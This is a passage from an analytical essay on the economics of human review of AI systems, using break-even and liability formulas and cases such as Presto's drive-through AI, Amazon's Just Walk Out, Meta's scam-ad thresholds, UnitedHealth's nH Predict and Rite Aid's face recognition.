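Human agents were a bigger obstacle to growth. Presto expected annual revenue of $17.6 million once it had 1,270 restaurants, or about $38 a day from each. Suppose that a restaurant takes 300 drive-through orders a day, and that a remote worker costs $5 an hour and spends 90 seconds on each order. These figures are invented, but with them Presto earns about 13 cents an order. Labour costs 12.5 cents an order if workers handle every order, and an average of 8.75 cents if they handle 70%. The revenue figure is probably too low for restaurants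 that use Presto's own software, because Presto paid another supplier, Hi Auto, about two-thirds of what it received from Checkers restaurants. The estimate still helps explain why Presto listed the need for fewer human agents among its business risks.

Krishna Gupta, Presto's chairman, had told Restaurant Business that "a pure, AI-only approach does not drive enough accuracy", but in 2024, under a new interim chief executive, Gee Lefevre, Presto launched an AI-only system. Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* reports that the company removed the remote workers and warned the restaurants in the test that the system would probably get worse before it got better. According to Restaurant Dive, the system passed an order to restaurant staff only when it detected that it couldn't finish. If it misheard an order without detecting the error,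 the order would go straight to the kitchen.

Lefevre described human-supported AI as accurate but costly, so the price of review was clearly part of the reason. He also argued that the remote workers stepped in too early, which kept the software from learning from unusual orders. Some kinds of oversight do have this drawback. A company learns that its system was wrong when a reviewer corrects a finished answer, but if the reviewer takes over halfway, it can't tell how often the system would have failed without help. Presto could have partly measured this with less risk by having the software complete its own version of each order while the worker entered the real one. The comparison would be imperfect because what a customer says next depends on what the software has just asked.

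Presto's finances probably had more to do with the timing. It ended 2023 with $3.4 million in available cash, and even after borrowing more in January, it expected to run out by the end of February 2024. For a company that short of cash, a dollar saved this month is worth far more than a dollar lost next year because a customer left, but the formula for the break-even failure rate counts the two equally.

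Presto saved money by no longer paying the remote workers, but the restaurants bore the cost of the errors, because they had to remake wrong orders and have their own staff step in when the software got stuck. Presto would lose money from those errors only if restaurants left. Its two largest voice contracts gave customers some power to do so. One allowed the customer to leave with two months' notice, and the other allowed the customer to withdraw individual restaurants where service fell below a minimum. Even so, a provider in this position may remove reviewers who are worth more to the provider and the restaurant combined than they cost.

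Lefevre said the new version's efficiency was "significantly higher" than the old one's, but declined to give numbers. Nasdaq suspended trading in Presto's shares that August. The episode therefore shows a company choosing to accept more errors, but not whether that choice was profitable.

### McDonald's and the option of stopping

McDonald's began testing automated ordering with IBM in 2021. According to CFO Dive, the company wanted to learn how much money the technology would save and how much it would speed up service. In an earlier trial at ten Chicago restaurants, McDonald's had reported that its system got 85% of orders right and that staff stepped in on about a fifth of orders. It ended the IBM test in 2024. CBS News' *McDonald's ends AI drive-thru orders* describes the results as mixed, and ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* mentions scores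 of complaints, many from customers whose orders the chatbot had misunderstood.

People make mistakes too, so only the errors that the AI adds should count against it, as with self-checkout and cashiers. Its accuracy was 85%, while Entrepreneur cites an Intouch Insight study in which up to 14% of drive-through orders were inaccurate in 2023. The two figures may not count the same mistakes, since the 85% concerns the ordering system and the 14% may include kitchen errors.

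McDonald's could have an employee check the AI, leave the AI unchecked, or give the job back to an employee. The third option limits when checking makes sense. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee spends 45 seconds on an order at $16 an hour, which costs 20 cents, and gets 5% of orders wrong. Each wrong order costs the restaurant $5. The AI costs 5 cents an order. Having an employee listen in adds 18 cents, since listening takes nearly as long as taking the order, and the employee catches 60% of the AI's errors. The totals, in cents per order, depend on how often the AI is wrong.

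| AI failure rate | AI alone | AI with an employee listening | Employee takes the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20 | 29 | 45 |
| 9% | 50 | 41 | 45 |
| 15% | 80 | 53 | 45 |

Each row has a different winner. Checking beats leaving the AI alone once the failure rate is above 6%, which is the break-even rate, c/(dL). But above 11% it is cheaper still to stop using the AI. If w is what an employee costs per order, h is the employee's error rate and a is the cost of the AI, that upper limit is

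(w + hL − a − c) / ((1 − d)L).

So human checking is the cheapest choice only within a range of failure rates, in this case from 6% to 11%. The range widens when checks cost less or catch more errors. It disappears if listening in costs more than 24 cents an order, because at any failure rate high enough to justify checking, it would be cheaper to have the employee take the order.

McDonald's decision would make sense if its system's failure rate was above the upper limit, although the company didn't explain it that way. It might also have wanted faster service or a different supplier. McDonald's said at the time that the test had given it confidence that voice ordering would be part of its restaurants' future, and Restaurant Dive reported in 2026 that the company planned to explore automated ordering again. A company that expects failure rates to fall has a good reason to stop and try again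 later, as long as it doesn't need its own customers' orders to improve the system.

### Taco Bell watches some of the time

In August 2025, Taco Bell publicly admitted that it was having second thoughts about voice AI, which it had put in more than 500 drive-throughs. Customers had complained about errors and delays, and some had placed prank orders. *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025), McGraw Hill's student summary of a Wall Street Journal story, concluded that only people could handle the task for now.

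Taco Bell expanded its drive-through voice AI, which was in more than 890 restaurants in 38 states by the end of June 2026, according to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus*. The company had reconsidered where and when to use the system. According to an interview extract in Briefly's *Taco Bell Reconsiders Voice AI Strategy at the Drive-Through*, it planned to advise each restaurant on when staff should use the AI and when they should monitor it and "jump in as necessary".

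Varying the supervision by time of day is sensible, because checking the AI and letting it make mistakes are both more expensive when the queue is long. At three in the afternoon, an employee with nothing else to do can listen to the AI at almost no extra cost. At lunchtime, the same employee has to leave the grill or the till to listen, but a mistake also delays everyone further back in the queue. Which effect is larger will differ between restaurants, so a single policy for all 890 would be wrong for many of them.

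Restaurants that stop monitoring could get more false orders than they did during a supervised trial, because pranksters, like shoppers who steal, may try harder when nobody is watching.

Taco Bell's public case for expanding AI order-taking relies mainly on benefits other than accuracy. The company claimed in a press release, reported by Restaurant Dive, that restaurants with the technology keep employees longer because staff can concentrate on hospitality. If that is true, the savings from replacing fewer workers could justify a failure rate that looks too high when the restaurant counts only order-taking time. However, the restaurants with the technology may already have had better managers or more stable staff.

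In tests by mystery shoppers, staff stepped in on 30% of AI orders at Taco Bell, 33% at Wendy's and 3% at Bojangles, according to The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion*. The article favours Hi Auto, which supplies Bojangles. A high intervention rate doesn't necessarily mean a high error rate, because an employee who steps in promptly may save the order. Intervention rates can also leave out help from people outside the restaurant. Presto's non-intervention rate counted only restaurant staff, and the SEC noted that when Presto licensed Hi Auto's system in 2021, Presto's executives understood that human agents supported it to some extent. Hi Auto may no longer use such agents, but a restaurant comparing suppliers should ask whether anyone besides its own staff helps with orders.

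A chain that judges its AI only by how rarely staff step in could lose money even as that rate falls, so it should also track how many orders come out right. With the invented figures above, an intervention that takes as long as an ordinary order costs 20 cents, so cutting the intervention rate from 30% to 3% would save an average of 5.4 cents per order. If the same change raised the share of wrong orders by 1.1 percentage points, at $5 per wrong order, the errors would cancel the saving.

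### Amazon's 700 reviews

Just Walk Out, Amazon's system for shops without checkouts, uses cameras, sensors and AI to work out what each shopper takes and charge for it afterwards. In its own shops, Amazon was both provider and deployer. It paid the human reviewers and lost money when the system missed an item, so it had a much stronger reason than Presto to weigh the cost of review against the cost of errors.

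The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* reports that, as of mid-2022, Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India who labelled video to train the Just Walk Out system and double-checked some sales. Amazon disputed the number but agreed that staff did both jobs. Retail Insight Network quotes Theo Wayt, the reporter who broke the story, as saying there were about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in May 2022. Amazon's internal target was 20 to 50. When the story spread again in April 2024, an Amazon executive told Axios, in *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024), that the idea of reviewers watching live shoppers was "completely not true". Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports* quotes a company statement that human reviewers are common for AI systems where accuracy is highly valued.

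Reviewing 700 of every 1,000 sales can make sense even if the system gets most of them right. As an invented example, suppose a review takes two minutes, a reviewer costs $4 an hour and catches 90% of errors, and a wrong bill costs Amazon $5. Each review then costs about 13 cents, so it is worth reviewing any sale with more than about a 3% chance of being wrong. If most sales had a 5% chance of being wrong, Amazon could save money by having a person review most of them. The review rate therefore reflects low wages in India as well as the quality of the AI.

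On the same figures, 700 reviews per 1,000 sales cost about 9 cents per sale, while the cashier in the self-checkout example cost 45 euro cents per basket. The reviewers alone probably didn't make Just Walk Out more expensive than a staffed checkout, though Amazon also had to pay for the cameras and sensors. Some of the reviews presumably helped to train the system as well as correct sales.

Later review also works better here than at a self-checkout, where the goods have already gone. Amazon has the shopper's payment details, so a reviewer can add a missed item to the bill before the charge goes through.

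### Why the system left the supermarket

Fortune reported in April 2024 that Amazon would remove Just Walk Out from its Fresh grocery stores as it remodelled them, and rely more on its Dash Cart, a trolley that lets shoppers scan items as they go. Retail Insight Network attributes the decision to human labelling that took too much labour and improved the system too little. Amazon gave other reasons. According to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, an executive said that people buying a lot of groceries want to see a running total, which the cart shows and Just Walk Out doesn't. An executive told Axios that the cost of providing carts doesn't rise with the shop's floor area.

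These explanations are compatible, because large baskets cause several problems at once. If the system identifies each item correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake in 3% of three-item baskets and in 33% of 40-item baskets. Reviewers would have to check a larger share of the large baskets and spend longer on each. Shoppers would also find it harder to notice an overcharge, and might trust the bill less. But if the cost of reviewers alone had been decisive, Amazon would have had little reason to keep selling the system to other shops.

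In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all its Go and Fresh shops, saying it hadn't found "the right economic model needed for large-scale expansion". Its Just Walk Out technology is unlikely to explain the Fresh closures, because Amazon had been removing it from those shops for nearly two years. Rent, location and competition could all have contributed to the closure of the Go shops, of which only 14 remained (Fortune, 2026).

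The system is still spreading. Amazon says it operates at more than 360 sites owned by other companies in five countries, and in the breakrooms of more than 40 of Amazon's own warehouses. VendingMarketWatch's *Evergreen Refreshments adds autonomous retail to Washington college campus* (2026) reported another site that September. Most of the examples Amazon gives are places where people buy a few things in a hurry, such as a hospital cafeteria where the wait fell from 25 minutes to three and a sports arena where fans can collect their food in 30 seconds.

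Deployers can accept more errors when a faster system brings in extra sales. A stadium kiosk has perhaps 15 minutes at half-time to serve drinks, and it loses a sale whenever someone gives up on the queue. If an AI checkout lets the kiosk serve 50 more people at a profit of $6 each, it earns an extra $300. It could then lose 30 drinks at a wholesale cost of $2 each and still be $240 better off. A supermarket that gets the same customers with or without an AI checkout has no extra profit to offset its losses, so it would have to be much stricter about the same failure rate.

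## Which harms never reach the deployer's accounts?

When a public agency's AI wrongly refuses a benefit claim, the applicant bears most of the harm, whereas a stadium operator whose kiosk lets a few drinks go unpaid bears the loss itself. Both may have compared the cost of checking with the cost of errors, but the agency's comparison leaves out most of the harm.

The deployer's share of the harm, s, shows how much difference this makes. A check prevents an average harm of pdL, but the deployer would have paid only pdsL of that. So checking saves the deployer money when the failure rate is above

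c / (dsL),

while it is worth its price to everyone taken together, including the deployer, when the failure rate is above

c / (dL).

The refund company in the earlier examples bore the whole $100 cost of each error. Suppose instead that it bears $25, in compensation and lost customers, and other people bear $75. If a review costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, the break-even error rate is 10% when counting only the company's losses and 2.5% when counting everyone's.

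| Failure rate | Harm prevented per check | Company's gain or loss | Other people's gain | Overall gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.80 | −$1.80 | $0.60 | −$1.20 |
| 5% | $4.00 | −$1.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 9% | $7.20 | −$0.20 | $5.40 | $5.20 |
| 12% | $9.60 | $0.40 | $7.20 | $7.60 |

At a 1% error rate, checking costs more than it saves the company and everyone else combined, and at 12% the company will check without being told to. Between those rates, the company can lose money by checking even when the total savings would exceed the cost. At 5%, checking 10,000 cases would cost the company $20,000 and save it $10,000, so it doesn't check, and other people lose $30,000 that checking would have saved them. At 9%, each skipped check saves the company 20 cents and costs others $5.40.

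The overall loss from a skipped check is largest just below the company's break-even error rate, where it approaches c(1/s − 1), or $6 here. If the company bore only a tenth of the harm, its break-even rate would be 25% and the loss could approach $18 per case. If it bore less than 2.5% of the harm, it wouldn't pay for checks even on a system that got every case wrong.

Some errors bring in money, such as when a shop scans an item twice and the customer pays for both. If an uncaught error earns a company $30 and costs it $25 in compensation and lost customers, the company gains $5, so its share of the harm is in effect negative. Having a reviewer catch such errors would then lose the company money, even if the reviewer worked for free.

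### A theory of the checking budget

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that AI is making work very cheap to produce, while checking it still takes scarce human time. In its model, the cost of checking a task is the reviewer's wage multiplied by the time the result takes to become known, divided by the reviewer's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years, and whoever approved it is responsible for it all that time. In the model, a firm uses AI without a check on any task that would cost more to check than the firm is willing to pay.

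The firm sets B to minimise the cost of checking plus the cost of whatever it leaves unchecked. In simpler symbols than theirs, that is

C(B) + ℓ × m × N × (1 − v(B)).

C(B) is spending on checks, N is the amount of work the AI does, v(B) is the share of it that the budget covers, and m is how far the AI's work departs from what people wanted. The important term is ℓ, the *priced liability*, which is what the firm itself pays per unit of bad unchecked work, through lawsuits, insurance premiums, fines or damage to its reputation. The firm raises its budget until the last increase costs as much as it saves:

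C′(B) = ℓ × m × N × v′(B),

where the primes stand for the effect of a small increase in B. If ℓ halves, the right-hand side halves, and the firm gives up checks that used to be worth their price. As ℓ approaches zero, checking saves the firm nothing and the budget falls to the minimum. The budget also rises with the amount of AI work and falls as the AI becomes more reliable.

Suppose each case has a 5% chance of containing a $100 error, so an unchecked case does $5 of harm on average. Having a perfect reviewer check a case costs between almost nothing and $8, with cases spread evenly across that range. A firm that paid for all the harm would check every case that cost less than $5 to check, or about 63% of them. One that paid for a quarter of the harm would check only those that cost less than $1.25, or about 16%, and one that paid for none would check none. The share of cases checked falls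 gradually as the firm pays for less of the harm, unlike under Deming's all-or-none rule, because some cases are cheaper to check than others.

Catalini and colleagues conclude that firms will hire expert reviewers in fields where failures are expensive for them, such as healthcare, finance and defence, but not where the harm is spread thinly over many people or the law is weakly enforced.

They also argue that firms check too little because checking produces knowledge that other firms can use, such as testing tools, legal precedents and lists of known failures. Each firm in the model pays the full cost of its own effort, but that effort makes checking easier for all of them. A firm that counts only a fraction of the total harm checks less than would be best for everyone.

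Liability alone may not solve this, which is easy to miss because the model uses one fraction for everything a firm fails to count. Suppose ten firms use similar AI systems, and a test that costs $3,000 to develop would prevent $1,000 of harm at each, or $10,000 in total. A firm that paid for all the harm from its own errors would still value the test at only $1,000, so it wouldn't develop it unless it could sell the test or share the cost with the others. If it paid for only a quarter of that harm, it would value the test at $250.

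These arguments are theoretical. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate priced liability or checking budgets from data, and they leave the full formal treatment to a later version. The claim that budgets collapse without liability also relies heavily on an implicit assumption that buyers pay no more for checked work. In the full profit formula, a firm's revenue depends on how much of its work it has checked, but the step that sets the budget leaves revenue out. A translation agency that charges extra for human review has a reason to review even if nobody can sue it.

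Catalini and colleagues expect buyers to pay more for work with credible proof of where it came from. But they also warn that if buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, they will choose the cheaper kind, which drives careful firms out of the market. The extra revenue also helps only when the buyer cares about the harm. An employer who buys an AI system to screen job applicants may not pay more to protect the applicants the system wrongly rejects.

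The model also assumes that checked work does no harm. In the experiments with human reviewers, people missed around half of the errors. If the reviewer in the $0-to-$8 example missed half, even a firm that paid for all the harm would check only 31% of cases, and errors would remain in the cases it checked. The prediction that firms check less when they pay for less of the harm still seems sound, since they have less reason to look for errors. It is much less certain that checking would fall almost to zero, or that full liability would fix the problem.

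### When the scammer is the customer

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses automated systems to estimate how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud. When the systems let a scam through, a user who pays Meta nothing loses money, while the scammer pays Meta for the advertising.

In November and December 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents they had obtained, in stories The Pulitzer Prizes has since republished. According to a document from late 2024, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from ads with clear signs of fraud, and showed users an estimated 15 billion of them a day. Scammers buy ads to make money, so the victims probably lost more than Meta earned. Before any fines or lost users, Meta profits when it fails to block such an ad.

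Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that level, it charged suspected fraudsters more for their ads. The threshold gives a rough idea of how Meta weighed its two possible mistakes. Let q be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, W the cost of banning an honest advertiser and M the cost of leaving a fraudster in place. A ban has an expected cost of (1 − q)W and leaving the advertiser alone has one of qM, so a ban is cheaper when q is above

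W / (W + M).

A 95% threshold for banning suspected fraudsters treats a wrongful ban as 19 times as costly as a missed fraudster.

That ratio is an inference and does not appear in anything Reuters quotes from the documents. It assumes that Meta chose the threshold to minimise some cost and that the systems' probabilities were accurate. If only 80% of the advertisers scored at 95% were fraudsters, the ratio at the threshold would be 4. The higher ad rates also matter because they make M the cost of a fraudster who stays but pays a penalty, which may be less than the cost of one who faces no restriction.

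The documents also show that in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers wasn't allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That is roughly 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta estimated it earned every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, an amount those ads earned in less than two months. According to the document that gives the $3.5 billion estimate, this income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement.

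Meta seems to have concentrated on scams that could harm its own interests. In 2022 it told staff to focus on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and big brands, a practice that might upset public figures and advertisers. In a plan from October 2024, it gave priority to countries where it feared regulators would act soon. Meta bears more of a victim's loss when the scammer uses a famous face or a government is about to investigate, though the victim loses just as much in other cases.

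A lower failure rate was evidently possible. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned ads from 19% of Meta's advertising revenue from China to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

Meta disputes much of this. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view, that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit, and that Meta has no policy of acting only when forced. He said the China team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. According to Stone, users' reports of scam ads fell by 58% in 18 months, and charging suspected fraudsters more led to fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

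If so, Meta gave up some income to reduce fraud, which a company that cared only about this year's accounts might not have done. The 58% is harder to interpret, because reports depend on how often users complain as well as how many scams they see. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters who messaged users, and people who get no answer may stop reporting. If Meta had to repay the victims, it would have little reason to limit the lost revenue to 0.15%, though how much it would spend is unknown.

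### Denials that nobody appeals

Victims who are a company's own customers can at least complain, but many don't. In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off care that the patients needed. Both patients had been members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. nH Predict, which comes from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how many days of care a patient needs after leaving hospital, based on records of about six million earlier patients.

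The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at age 91. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, reports that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. According to Potter, a critic of health insurers, the plaintiffs' central allegation is that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, that only about 0.2% appealed, and that the company knew this.

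The 90% covers only denials that patients appealed, but social media posts have presented it as the algorithm's error rate. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the denials they accept may be wrong much less often. Even so, the allegation describes how harm can stay out of a company's accounts. Patients would appeal 20 out of 10,000 denials and win 18 of those appeals. If 10% of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, there would be 1,016 wrongful denials, and the insurer would have to correct fewer than 2% of them. It would keep the money it should have spent on care in the other 998 cases.

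The figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are less extreme. Potter cites data showing that insurers denied 3.2 million requests for treatment in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Those denials cover all kinds of care, and many didn't involve AI, so they can't confirm or refute the 0.2% figure. But if nH Predict's patients appealed at the same rate, about 88% of their denials would still go unchallenged.

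UnitedHealth has said it uses the tool merely as "a guide", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. If so, a person makes the decision and can correct the tool. The same article describes a report by the health news site STAT that managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected number of days. For a 20-day projection, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an average over many patients, staff would have more freedom with each one, but they still couldn't often extend stays without shortening others. A reviewer working under such a goal has a low catch rate however carefully she reads the file, because her employer discourages her from acting on what she finds.

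No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent other members in a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Any damages after a trial would therefore reach UnitedHealth's accounts more than five years after Lokken's injury.

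*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, argues that members paid too much for their insurance because they expected a proper review of their claims and got nH Predict instead. If a court accepted this argument, UnitedHealth could owe money even to members who never contested a denial. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence that would bar such claims because the premiums were filed with regulators, but the plaintiffs say it has raised this too late.

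### Police calls from one Walmart

When a shop catches a thief at self-checkout, taxpayers pay for the police response. In April 2024, Walmart removed the self-checkout machines from its store in Shrewsbury, Missouri. Men's Journal's *Walmart Makes Sudden Self-Checkout Decision After Alarming Police Data*, which credits a local newspaper, reports that police responded to 509 calls from the store between January and May 2024 and 183 in the same months of 2025, and that arrests fell from 108 to 49.

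If an average call occupied two officers for half an hour (an invented figure), the 326 fewer calls would have freed about 15 officer-hours a week. Walmart's local tax bill presumably doesn't rise each time it calls the police, so a manager comparing cashiers' wages with the value of stolen goods would have had no reason to count those hours.

The comparison covers a single store and includes no similar store that kept its machines. According to Gray News' *A Walmart location is replacing self-checkout lanes with staffed checkout aisles* (2024), the removal began in mid-April 2024 and Walmart expected it to take about two weeks, so the "before" period includes about a month with no machines. If calls dropped to their 2025 level as soon as the machines were gone, the real fall was about 69%, not the 64% calculated from the totals. If calls had started to fall before April, something else contributed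 to the decline. Monthly figures would help show which happened.

Other things could explain part of the change. Shoplifting fell nationally in 2025, though by much less than 64%. The store may have become less inclined to call the police, and not every call concerns theft. 40 South News reports that a Walmart in nearby Maplewood generated 1,472 police calls in a year, some about drug use, drunkenness and car accidents. But theft was certainly keeping the Shrewsbury Police Department busy. Its *Police Crime Report 04/01/24 To 04/07/24* (2024) shows that officers responded to 27 shoplifting incidents along the store's stretch of road in the first week of April 2024, although some were probably at other shops.

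A Walmart spokesman told KSDK, a local television station, that the company had considered feedback from staff and customers, shopping patterns and local business needs in deciding to remove self-checkout. He did not mention theft, possibly to preserve good relations. The police chief, Lisa Vargas, thanked Walmart for "taking initiative". Self-checkout had been taking up her officers' time, but the town had little say over whether Walmart used it, short of passing a law on checkout staffing.

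### False matches at Rite Aid

Shops can also reduce their own losses by using systems whose errors harm customers. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to alert staff when a suspected shoplifter came in. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees who acted on them followed customers, searched them, told them to leave, called the police or accused them of theft, sometimes in front of their families. Rite Aid settled in December 2023 and accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance, so the allegations never went to trial.

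A system like this can be profitable for the shop even if most of its alerts are wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 100,000 visits are by people on the shop's list. The system flags 90 of those visits and 0.5% of the others, which makes about 500 false alerts, or 85% of the total. Each correct alert saves the shop $50 and every alert costs $1 in staff time, so the shop gains about $3,900. If false alerts do more than about $8 of harm each, on average, to the customers they affect, the system does more harm than good. Being searched for stolen goods in front of one's children is surely worse than that, though many false alerts may lead only to a second glance.

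In the earlier formula, the deployer bore F, the cost of each false alarm, and so had a reason to keep false alarms rare. At Rite Aid, customers bore most of the harm. According to the FTC, Rite Aid didn't test the system's accuracy before using it or ask its suppliers whether they had, and it never tracked the rate of false matches afterwards. Even without a study, Rite Aid could have noticed that the system flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country and matched customers with people whose original offence had happened thousands of miles away.

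Rite Aid nominally had human oversight, because every alert went to an employee before it affected a customer. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid didn't adequately train these employees or warn them that the system could be wrong. A later version of the system let them report a "bad match," and Rite Aid required them to do so but didn't make sure they did. Rite Aid also didn't tell customers about the technology, so someone accused by mistake couldn't have known what to complain about.

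False matches were also more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly White ones, according to the complaint. An average failure rate would have hidden this difference. By the time of the settlement, the system had been out of use for about three years and Rite Aid was in bankruptcy. Bankruptcy can also keep harm out of a deployer's accounts, because a company can't pay for more damage than its assets cover.

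### What other people gain from tolerance

Human checks can also have drawbacks for outsiders. A customer waits while a reviewer reads the file, and a reviewer sometimes overrules a decision that was right. A deployer that skips the check spares people both, but its accounts usually don't show this benefit.

These benefits raise the social break-even rate. Suppose the reviewer at the company that bears a quarter of each $100 error raises as many false alarms as in the earlier refund example, but customers bear the cost. The social rate rises from 2.5% to 3.7%, while the company's own rate stays at 10%. The two rates would be equal only if the wait also cost the average customer about $5, which is the value of ten minutes to someone who values their time at $30 an hour. Waiting for a refund costs far less than that when the claim sits in a queue while the customer does other things. A delay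 at a busy drive-through could well cost that much, because one delayed order holds up every car behind it.

The formula already includes most of the benefit of lower prices, which defenders of automation also cite. When the company saves $2 by not checking, that saving counts once, whether the company keeps it or competition forces it to pass the money on, so adding the lower price as a further benefit would count the same $2 twice. The lower price adds a benefit only for people who would otherwise go without the service. An AI system that makes mistakes may still be a great improvement for someone who could never have afforded a lawyer, and its errors should be compared with having no help at all.

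Faster service benefits customers when they get it, and the many shoppers who choose self-checkout presumably like it. But when Walmart extended its return to cashiers to a South Philadelphia store in 2026, it said the aim was better customer service. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also mentions a 2024 study which found that self-checkout can make customers less loyal. Self-checkout saves cashiers' time partly by having customers spend their own time scanning.

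The strongest argument for tolerating errors is that a stricter system would wrongly refuse more people. Meta's 95% certainty threshold for banning advertisers protects fraudsters, but it also protects small businesses that might lose most of their sales if a machine banned them by mistake. The manager who oversaw the 0.15% limit noted that it covered lost revenue from both scams and "benign" ads blocked in error. If Meta banned advertisers at 50% certainty, nearly half of those just above that threshold could be honest.

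But that concern alone doesn't justify a threshold of 95%. If a wrongful ban costs an honest business $5,000 and a missed fraudster takes $5,000 from users, a threshold of 50% minimises the total harm. If the wrongful ban costs three times as much as the missed fraudster, the best threshold is 75%. It reaches 95% only if the honest business loses 19 times as much as the fraudster's victims. A quick human review and a right of appeal would make a wrongful ban less costly, and so allow a lower threshold, but Meta would have to pay for the reviewers while its users received most of the benefit.

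## Can liability and insurance make deployers count those harms?

If a court made Meta repay people who lose money to scam ads, Meta would have a reason to pay for more reviewers. The damages a deployer expects to pay raise its share of the harm, s. If the refund company that bears $25 of each $100 error also had to pay its victims the other $75 every time, its break-even failure rate would fall from 10% to the social rate of 2.5%.

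Whether the company has to pay depends on the rule the court applies. Under *strict liability*, whoever causes a harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under *negligence*, they pay only if they took less care than they should have. Courts mostly use negligence and keep strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives, according to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey by an economist at Harvard Law School.

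### Paying for every error or only for carelessness

In the simplest case, strict liability and negligence lead to the same amount of care. Suppose the refund system gets 5% of claims wrong, and every victim who is entitled to damages collects them in full. If the company skips checks, errors cost it $5 per claim on average under either rule, because a court applying negligence would find it careless. If it checks, it pays $3 per claim under strict liability: $2 for the reviewer and $1 for the errors the reviewer misses. Under negligence it pays only the $2, because it was careful, and its customers bear the other $1. Checking is therefore cheaper for the company under both rules.

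The $1 affects whether the company uses AI at all. Suppose the AI saves $2.50 per claim compared with having staff decide, after allowing for staff mistakes. Under strict liability, the company would go back to using staff because the AI's checks and errors would cost it $3 per claim. Under negligence, it would keep the AI because it would pay only $2, but each claim would leave the company and its customers together 50 cents worse off. Shavell proves the general result that negligence can make people careful each time they do something risky, but they will do it too often.

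Negligence also works badly for precautions that a court can't observe, such as how often a driver looks in the mirror. A court can establish that a company employed a reviewer, but it would struggle to find out how closely she read the files. A company that only has to look careful can hire someone who approves everything. If it had to pay for every error, it would have a reason to find out how many its reviewer catches.

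Under strict liability, victims who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves. Courts can address this problem by denying damages to careless victims. The problem hardly arises for many AI errors, such as a screening system's mistake about a job applicant, because the victim can do little to prevent them.

### The barge with nobody aboard

Under negligence, a court has to decide whether skipping human review was careless. The best-known American test comes from a 1947 case that also concerned a missing human. A barge broke loose and sank in New York harbour after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand compared B, the burden of a precaution, with P, the probability of an accident, and L, the loss it would cause. Under what lawyers now call the *Hand formula*, it is negligent to leave out the precaution if

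B < PL.

For human review, B is the cost per check, c. A check prevents only the errors that the reviewer catches, so the probability that matters is pd, the failure rate times the catch rate. Skipping review is therefore negligent if

c < pdL.

This is the same break-even calculation, except that L now includes the harm to everyone. By this test, the refund company is careless if it skips checks when the failure rate is above 2.5%.

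A court will seldom have such exact figures. The company may never have measured its failure rate, and it has a reason not to, because if it finds a rate of 5% and still doesn't check the output, the measurement is strong evidence against it in a lawsuit. A court could remove that reason by also applying the formula to the decision not to measure. In the earlier example of a new model, reviewing 200 claims cost $400 and knowing the failure rate was worth up to $8,000, so it would be careless not to measure it.

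Judges and juries also see only the case that went wrong. If a $2 check would remove a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 million injury, it prevents only $1 of expected harm, and skipping it isn't negligent under the formula. But the injured person's lawyer will ask why the company didn't spend $2 to prevent a $1 million injury.

In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia decided a case against Air Canada without any such calculation. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page of the airline's website said they couldn't. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It rejected Air Canada's argument that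 the airline wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said.

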